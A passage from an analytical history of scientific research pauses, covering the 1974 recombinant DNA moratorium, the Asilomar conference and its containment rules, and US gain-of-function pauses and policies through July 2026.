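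The moratorium asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or until there were adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition later let biologists resume without knowing whether the feared organisms were dangerous. The signers also asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee hazard tests and write guidelines. They set no fixed end date for the moratorium, but they proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when someone would try to end it.

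### Did everyone observe the moratorium?

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". There is some good evidence of compliance. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, wrote to hundreds of colleagues that he was stopping type 1 experiments he had already begun. David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside polio research that would have used the technique. Neither Fredrickson nor Yi names anyone who broke the moratorium.

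Still, nobody inspected laboratories, so nobody could have known that every laboratory complied. The promise was also fairly easy to keep, because it lasted seven months and covered a limited set of experiments in a technique about a year old.

Some virologists had recently broken a similar promise. Andrew Lewis, an NIH researcher, had hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce on their own. At his urging, the NIH supplied such viruses to outside researchers only if they signed an agreement to take precautions, and some broke it. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim that the moratorium was widely observed and that nobody has documented a breach.

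### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, about 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of people.

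Separate panels had prepared reports on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from animals and plants. The plasmid panel's long, cautious report annoyed much of the audience. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of the panel's members had handled organisms that could cause one. They admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the panel's restrictions.

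The virus panel proposed relying mostly on existing safety rules for tumour viruses. Lewis, the panel's only dissenter, wrote a minority report asking researchers to wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, the panel revised its report to endorse most of what he wanted.

The panel on animal and plant DNA had the hardest task. Its members feared that a foreign gene might make a bacterium produce a toxin, make it more infectious, or get into the cells of another species. They could find out only by doing the kind of experiments they were proposing to restrict.

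Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped break the deadlock by promoting biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids disabled so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Biologists could use these without first determining whether a new gene was harmful. One group stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria.

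On the third evening, the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, described how an injured worker might sue them and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up making their rules. Fredrickson thinks these talks made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

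The organisers worked through the night on a draft statement. The next morning Brenner called for a vote on ending the pause and proceeding with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. The details were more contentious. At noon Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, and Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had warned earlier that guidelines might become law.

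### Matching containment to risk

In the published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and advised researchers to start with strict precautions and relax them if the evidence allowed.

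Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Most experiments with resistance genes and animal viruses, the subjects of the moratorium, could go ahead under containment.

The NIH adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines gave each permitted experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. The EK levels were named after *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s.

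| Level | What the researcher needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating mists of droplets |
| P3 | A whole laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
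| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

The physical and biological barriers fail for different reasons, so a broken air filter does not make a disabled bacterium hardier. Nuclear plants apply the same idea, called double contingency. Berg and colleagues allowed researchers to use a weaker physical barrier if they had good evidence for a stronger biological one.

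Even at the EK2 survival rate of one in 100 million, a large experiment could leave many survivors. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres contain about 10¹³. If all of them escaped, about 100,000 would survive, compared with about 100 from a test tube holding 10 millilitres. This helps to explain why the scientists at Asilomar treated large cultures as a separate danger.

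The gene for human insulin shows how the classification worked. Biologists wanted to clone it so that bacteria could make the hormone for people with diabetes. The main concern was that a researcher who put random pieces of human DNA into bacteria might also clone a dormant virus that could infect people. DNA from humans and other primates seemed most likely to contain one. The Asilomar statement therefore assigned the experiment to a moderate-risk laboratory with disabled bacteria. The equivalent experiment with frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory and the safest available bacteria. Under the NIH guidelines, anyone cloning the human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

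Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and his collaborators avoided the guidelines by building an insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines did not cover this work because the collaborators had written every letter of the sequence themselves, so the gene could not contain a hidden virus, which was the hazard behind the rule. Genentech and its partners announced bacterial production of human insulin in September 1978.

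### Rules in a commercial race

Other scientists in the insulin race did worse. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH had not yet certified. Yi describes this as a mistake, but after the laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February, it kept working with the clones into March before destroying them.

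The group then published an insulin experiment that used a certified plasmid. It finished the work only three weeks after the plasmid was certified, and some people suspected that it had not done the experiment as described. A journalist who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Biologists had kept their promise to pause in 1974, but that pause was short and came before there was much money to be made. By 1977 the rules had lasted longer, and several teams were competing to produce a valuable drug.

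The rules also had a gap. They bound researchers who took NIH money, and companies followed them only if they chose to.

### Cambridge holds its own hearing

In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in their city. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often fought with the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council opened hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, and scientists argued for and against the laboratory. Two weeks later, the council voted for a three-month moratorium.

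The council also set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. Its members had no scientific training, but after months of studying the evidence they recommended rules close to the experts' NIH guidelines. Cambridge then became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Capron had told the scientists that the public should have a say, and some of them had feared what it would decide. LeMoult (2026) reports in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* that people now see the hearings as a model of public participation.

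Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law. Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg spent much of 1976 and 1977 arguing against such laws, and wrote to a senator that the episode had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

### Testing the fears

In 1975 Berg and colleagues wrote that biologists had little information on how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less on whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival. Biologists also knew nothing, they wrote, about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. Berg and colleagues gave these questions high priority, but noted that the people who made recombinant DNA did not usually do this kind of research.

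Some evidence on survival already existed. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had told the Asilomar meeting about experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid panel had considered such evidence too, but the debate moved too fast for participants to take it in. Scientists dismissed the idea that K-12 might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen under normal conditions only after a 1977 meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts.

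An early experiment with plants was also reassuring. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues put a plant virus's DNA into a plasmid, copied the plasmid in *E. coli*, and found that it did not infect test plants (*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, 1977).

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH led the best-known test, which came close to the experiment that had worried Pollack. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, because infection is easy to detect in mice. The guidelines called for P4 containment, so the research had to wait for a suitable laboratory. According to Time, the NIH was preparing two, one of them a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire on its campus near Washington.

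The team first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected. This was reassuring because the most likely accident was a laboratory worker swallowing something.

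In the main experiment, the team inserted polyoma's complete DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into disabled *E. coli*, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Cloning made polyoma far less infectious. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice, but injected recombinant DNA containing two copies joined end to end could, probably because the animals' cells could recover an intact virus from the pair.

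The historian Susan Wright criticises how scientists planned the tests. Grist reports her account of a meeting where they chose weakened bacteria that were unlikely to do harm. One participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but be a political mistake. Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright adds that some test animals developed tumours, and Grist says that no major journal published the disturbing results. That is too strong, because the researchers who ran the tests published their work on tumours in hamsters in *Science* in 1979.

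The criticism of the design is more serious. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition assumed the worst wherever they lacked data, so their favourable answer also covered milder cases. By contrast, a test with disabled bacteria shows that the approved system was safe, but provides much less evidence about a hardier strain that might pick up the same plasmid.

### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

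The first major relaxation came in December 1978, before the main polyoma papers appeared. The discovery of introns had provided another reason for it. Introns are stretches of DNA that interrupt many animal genes, and cells must cut the matching stretches out of the RNA copy before using it to make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random piece of human DNA in *E. coli* was unlikely to produce a working human protein, harmful or otherwise. Nobody at Asilomar could have made this argument in 1975, because introns were still unknown.

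Introns weakened the case for treating mammalian DNA as especially dangerous, though a toxin gene from another bacterium would still work in *E. coli*. After 1978 the NIH revised its guidelines about every three months but did not abandon them. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that the safety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

The halt therefore ended in stages. In 1975, biologists relied on the second part of the condition for ending it, accepting containment before they knew how serious the hazards were. They met much of the first part, evaluating the hazards, between 1977 and 1979.

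### A model, a mistake or a narrow bargain?

Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and no epidemic from recombinant bacteria has ever appeared. Fredrickson argues that people should judge Asilomar only by what the participants knew at the time, not by how the research turned out. By that standard the 1974 letter looks reasonable, because Berg's staff had all been exposed to SV40, other laboratories wanted to put it into gut bacteria, and nobody had tested what would happen if they did.

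Watson's complaint is stronger against the strict containment rules that followed the moratorium. The moratorium lasted seven months, but the rules lasted until the end of 1978. Biologists could probably have shortened that period by inviting more infectious disease specialists to Asilomar and starting the hazard tests sooner. The harm to medicine is unclear, since Genentech produced human insulin while the strict rules were still in place.

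Admirers of the pause see scientists who stopped promising work without being ordered to. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg thought that early caution may have contributed to the technology's later success. The Asilomar conference has become a standard reference point for other fields, and *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow its example. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise a fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original conference had become a "mythical sort of event".

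Much of the recent historical work concerns what the organisers left out. In December 1974 some Boston-area members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, formed a branch to press for public control of genetic engineering. The organisers considered inviting a member of the branch, Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz at MIT, but did not invite him after he proposed to discuss eugenics and who should direct the research. The article *spineless again*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes Wright's view that the conference was "an inherently political event", designed to support a decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation may secure public acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run.

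The agenda also omitted financial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter asking others to hold off on experiments. Yi shows that the application caused trouble before the conference. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers giving up their claims as inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January 1975. Berg feared that publicity would derail the safety discussions. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss it.

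Stanford argued that it could use patent licences to make companies follow the safety rules, and Cohen said that he would not gain personally. The licences might have helped with companies, which the NIH could not control, but the breach in San Francisco gives little reason to think that patents made academic laboratories more careful. The historian Matthew Cobb argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that if the patent had become known in time, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. The signers did not necessarily exaggerate or understate the danger for money, but the public was relying on their judgement without knowing that two of them were named on a valuable patent application.

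Weapons are a harder case. The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Participants thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with the problem. Debating weapons might have made them less complacent, but a voluntary agreement among biologists could not have stopped a secret state programme.

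The narrow agenda probably helped Berg's guests reach a decision. They had one main question, whether to resume and under what precautions, and they could vote on it. The 2025 meeting brought together 300 people from six continents, including activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous communities, to discuss subjects from biological weapons to mirror life. They produced 27 statements, each needing support from only a tenth of those present, and did not try to agree on a common position.

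## What did the pauses on gain-of-function research stop?

Unlike the biologists of 1974, who stopped before anyone had made the organisms they feared most, the influenza researchers who announced a pause in January 2012 had already made theirs. Two NIH-funded laboratories had produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to model how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, probably from infected birds, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments suggested that mutations could change that.

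In late 2011 the two draft papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. The board could not block publication, but it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it changed its mind and recommended publishing revised versions in full. The vote was unanimous for one paper and 12 to 6 for the other, and both were published that year.

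The dispute also brought the phrase "gain of function" into public use. Geneticists use it for any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and many such mutations are harmless. In politics it came to mean making a pathogen more dangerous, and people in later arguments often meant different things by it.

### The researchers' own pause

On 20 January 2012, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the two studies, and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they would do no research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

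The signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had asked colleagues to wait for an evaluation of the hazards or for adequate containment. The influenza researchers set easier conditions. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), the letter that ended their pause, lists the pause's purposes as explaining the benefits of the work, describing the safety measures, and giving governments and other organisations time to review their rules. None of these required new findings about the viruses. The researchers concluded that their aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others, because the World Health Organization had since issued advice on laboratory safety and several governments had reviewed their conditions for the research.

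The people whose work was on hold also decided when the conditions for resuming it had been met. In October 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and a third researcher had already argued for resuming, in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*. The decision to resume had one large exception. Laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories elsewhere, were to wait until the US government had settled its own terms, which it did a month later.

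The pause delayed a narrow class of experiments for about a year, and slightly longer for US-funded work, but it did not delay the two papers. The researchers closed their letter by arguing that an H5N1 virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of the work outweighed the risks. But a natural danger justifies the research only if the research reduces that danger by more than the laboratory work adds to it, and their letter contains no estimate of either amount.

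### Accidents and a funding freeze

The American terms, published on 21 February 2013, covered H5N1 research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) treats them as the model for the later review policies. Under this model, officials define which work needs extra review, list the conditions it must meet, and give the decision to people ranked above the agency that wants to fund it.

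The most important condition in 2013 was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying such a virus could help people prepare for it. A virus that would never evolve naturally can start an outbreak only if it escapes from a laboratory or somebody misuses it, so the research would create the danger it was supposed to guard against.

The next pause followed several mistakes in 2014 at the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose laboratories should have been among the safest in the country. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of killed ones. Someone found vials of smallpox virus that should have been disposed of 35 years earlier. A sample of a mild bird flu strain turned out to be contaminated with deadly H5N1. None of these incidents involved a pathogen that researchers had deliberately enhanced,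 so they were evidence about how often good laboratories make mistakes rather than about the flu experiments themselves.

Scientists drew opposite conclusions. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. They added that its results are often unexpected, which makes risks and benefits hard to assess accurately. But if the benefits can't be foreseen for that reason, the same is true of the dangers.

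On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research that experts could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause applied to every federal agency, so that researchers could not take a project refused by one agency to another. It would last until a broad review had produced a new policy.

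The NIH institute that funds most research on infectious disease sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Some of these projects may not have stayed frozen throughout the pause, because agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. At least two did, since officials reviewed them in 2018, after the pause had ended.

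The government used the time to hold two international meetings and to pay a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an analysis of risks and benefits, which it delivered in April 2016. Some researchers doubted that any such analysis could settle the matter. As the Congressional Research Service explains, analysts must make assumptions about future events, and people disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Data on accidents are also scarce. Laboratories report only some of them to the NIH or other agencies, and nobody collects them all in one place. Physicists who worried about colliders could count the cosmic rays that had struck the Earth over billions of years, whereas anyone estimating the chance that an engineered virus will escape lacks even a full count of ordinary laboratory accidents. Defenders of the method answer that other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete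 data.

Earlier rules had named particular viruses. In May 2016 the biosecurity board recommended deciding which work needed review by what the experiment was likely to produce, whatever organism it started with. The White House adopted most of this in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services turned it into a working procedure that December. The department could then resume its funding, after a pause of three years and two months. No other department issued a procedure, so the pause formally remained in place for the others.

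### Four proposals in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, a proposal needed department-level review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The reviewers considered eight criteria. One was that the pathogen should be a credible source of a future human pandemic, a looser version of the No Blue Sky principle. Others were that the benefits should justify the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question as well. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's scientific panel, thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

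Only four proposals went through the review in seven years. Reviewers approved the two left over from the funding pause, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. From a third, submitted in 2019, the department funded only the parts that did not involve enhanced pandemic pathogens. It turned down the fourth in 2024. Epstein reports that the low total surprised people who had helped write the policy.

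The demanding definition partly explains this. To qualify, a virus had to both spread easily and be deadly, and surveillance and vaccine work was exempt even if it enhanced a pathogen. But a survey suggests that the definition may not be the whole explanation. Of 361 biosafety professionals who answered the question, 63 said that their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several may have worked at the same place, but their answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research. Epstein thinks that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review, and finds neither possibility reassuring.

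Researchers may also have avoided proposing work that they expected reviewers to reject. This effect of the framework could have been large, but no count of decisions would include it. The department did not publish how many proposals researchers withdrew after referral, and its web page about approved projects is no longer active.

The best-known argument about the framework's reach concerned research on modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the NIH helped to fund. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the project. But it made the grant conditional on the researchers stopping work and telling the NIH if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who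 headed the NIH institute responsible for the grant, denied it. Epstein attributes the dispute largely to different uses of the term. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that met the definition for special review.

### A new policy, then an order to stop

The COVID-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research a matter of public anger. The pandemic began in Wuhan, and people still disagree about whether the virus came from animals, as many virologists think, or from a laboratory. Epstein found no definitive evidence either way. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that a research accident was the likely source, while the Democratic minority considered both explanations plausible.

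The pandemic also exposed a flaw in the 2017 definition, regardless of where the virus came from. COVID-19 killed only a small percentage of the people it infected but still overwhelmed much of the world, and a rule limited to highly virulent pathogens might have missed a virus like it. In 2023 the biosecurity board therefore recommended covering moderately virulent and moderately transmissible pathogens too, and ending the exemption for surveillance and vaccine work.

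The White House issued a new policy along these lines in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy widened special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about risky projects.

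To Epstein's surprise, the No Blue Sky principle was gone from the policy. Researchers still had to show that the benefits justified the risks, but a benefit could now be general knowledge that might someday prove useful. Nobody can quantify that kind of benefit, so a determined applicant could claim that it justified almost any risk. Epstein also pointed out that the policy covered only changes to a pathogen, so it missed harmless microbes that researchers made dangerous and new pathogens designed from scratch.

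The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That same week President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

In the meantime, agencies had to decide what to suspend. The NIH's working definition, which the University of Maine relayed to its staff in *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covered any study that might cause disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, even if the result could not cause a pandemic. The NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026),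 a translation of a *Science* article. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to cause a sudden, dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

### The rules of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones on which it was built. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

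- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening immunity to it, or the protection that a vaccine gives
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

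The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or serious losses to farming. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both tests. A 2012 policy also used seven experimental effects as criteria, but it applied them only to 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and research that matched was reviewed further rather than automatically refused.

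Work that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get funding, but it first has to go to a new independent review body, whose members should include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The researchers submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and the body should give its recommendation within 90 days. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has presented this as ending a system in which funding agencies assessed their own projects.

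The border between the two categories is therefore important, but it is vague. The policy bans research that carries a substantial risk of a listed outcome and requires a review of research that has the potential for one. It defines potential as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider more than trivial, but it does not define how much risk is substantial. A footnote adds that the benefits of research towards vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against the harm, without making clear whether a large enough benefit could allow a project that would otherwise be banned.

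If research appears to meet the definition at any point, even unexpectedly, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency and two contacts at the institution within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years. The same penalties apply to scientists who deliberately make a false statement that a project raises no concern. The review body may check up to a quarter of all no-concern statements each year.

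The duty to halt is useful because most of the harm from a dangerous result comes later, when people grow more of the organism, send it to colleagues or publish how they made it. But the duty takes effect only after the organism exists, and it depends on scientists to notice a result that could end their own project. The threat of punishment for failing to notice may make them look harder, or it may lead them to choose experiments that wouldn't produce such a result.

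The largest gap in the ban is privately funded research. The president can attach conditions to federal grants, but extending the ban to everyone would take an act of Congress or new regulations under an existing law. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report any dangerous work it does with other money, but none of the policy's penalties would stop the work. The government only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get grants later. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

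Computational work is also mostly exempt. A scientist may develop software for designing biological agents, or use it to design one, unless the project involves a country or organisation on a government list of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights the one provision on this subject: a group of officials who will monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet. The exemption protects a great deal of harmless research. It is easy to justify while making an organism remains the difficult step, but less so as that step gets easier, because a design can be copied and sent abroad in seconds.

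None of this is fully working yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension that began in 2025 in place until the review body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. Under the policy, funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to instruct research institutions, and departments have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own rules. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged projects as paused and listed no such guidance. None appears to have come out by early December. Some of those projects have now been on hold for about a year and a half, several months longer than the 2012 moratorium, without a decision on whether they were dangerous.

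### Too narrow, too broad, or both

People who want stricter control can point out that reviewers under the 2017 framework saw fewer than one proposal a year, while dozens of institutions may have been doing relevant work. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer to them. They also argue that safer methods, such as computer models and weakened viruses, can provide much of the knowledge, or that the money would do more good if spent on vaccines that work against many strains.

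Many virologists reply that safer experiments may show that a virus could change in a worrying way, but that only a test with the real virus can answer the main question of whether it could acquire the ability to cause a pandemic. Supporters of the research also say that it helps health officials decide which mutations to look for in wild strains and which vaccines to stockpile. The second item on the 2026 list is therefore a particular problem for them, because one way to learn whether a vaccine will keep working is to find out which changes in the virus would defeat it.

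The government says its policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. But ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, expects the policy's broad categories to "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious disease. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and better training. That would reduce the risk of accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

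The two camps agree more about the policy's wording than their conclusions suggest. Lipsitch, who wants tighter control, says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes that its purpose is to discourage all infectious disease research. Both worry that uncertainty will discourage studies with almost no risk. The tuberculosis and antibody projects are good evidence that this has already happened, at least under the temporary definition.

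### Defining work by a result nobody has seen

Each American rule has tried to describe dangerous work a little differently.

| Rule | Work it covers | What follows | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses likely to become more harmful or transmissible | No federal money without an exemption | 18 letters to 14 institutions |
| Framework, 2017 | Any pathogen likely to end up highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review by the department | Four proposals reviewed |
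| Policy, 2024 | Any pathogen likely to end up spreading widely and causing moderate to severe disease | Review by institution, funder and department | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| Executive order, 2025 | At the NIH, work that makes a disease agent more harmful or transmissible | Suspension | 40 NIH projects suspended in 2025 |
| Policy, 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, if society could suffer serious harm | No federal money | Not yet in full operation |

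A list of named viruses is easy to apply, because scientists know which virus they are working with. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous an experiment is, since most work on a listed virus is routine and the next threat may come from something that is not on the list. A definition based on an experiment's result addresses the danger directly, but officials have to make their decision before the result is known.

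Some researchers consider this a fatal objection to any rule about what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce. They say that if they knew what they would get, they would not need to do the experiment. Gronvall makes much the same point about the 2026 policy. Epstein answers that any rule meant to prevent harm has to work from predictions, since it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it. Both are right, but the objection is weakened by the fact that scientists usually know what they are trying to produce and choose their methods accordingly, even if they rarely know exactly what they will get. The bird flu researchers of 2011, for example, were looking for changes that would let the virus spread between mammals. Prediction helps much less with accidental discoveries.

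This hypothetical example illustrates how much a prediction can achieve. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 proposals would create a dangerous pathogen, and that officials can choose between three definitions.

| Definition | Dangerous projects stopped, out of 5 | Harmless projects stopped, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 | 10 |
| Medium | 4 | 50 |
| Broad | 5 | 200 |

Under the medium definition, officials stop 50 harmless projects, more than 12 for every dangerous one they stop, and still miss one dangerous project. Virologists could fairly complain about the harmless projects stopped, and their critics about the dangerous one missed. Changing to the broad definition catches that last dangerous project but stops 150 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous project could start a pandemic, unless one of the 150 would have led to a vaccine that stopped a natural pandemic.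 Because dangerous projects are rare, most of the work that any cautious rule stops will be harmless, so stopping many harmless projects does not by itself prove that a rule is bad. The tuberculosis suspensions are harder to defend, because anyone could have seen in advance that those projects were unlikely to cause a pandemic.

Real officials cannot fill in such a table. They never learn which of the experiments they stopped would have been dangerous, and an approved project that ends without an accident may have been safe or merely lucky. Engineers who calculate nuclear safety margins can test their predictions against thousands of experiments that became critical. Reviewers of pathogen research have made very few decisions and get almost no feedback on them.

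The condition that the NIH attached to the Wuhan grant partly avoids this problem. It required the researchers to stop if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the original concentration, which they could measure, so the NIH did not have to predict whether the virus would be dangerous. A rule like this is much clearer than "substantial risk", and an inspector can check the laboratory's records against it. But growth in a laboratory culture is only a rough guide to how a virus would behave in people, so a virus could stay below the limit and still be dangerous. The researchers also can't measure growth until they have made the virus, and by then a single infected worker might be enough to carry it out of the building.

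## Can research be stopped before the dangerous organism exists?

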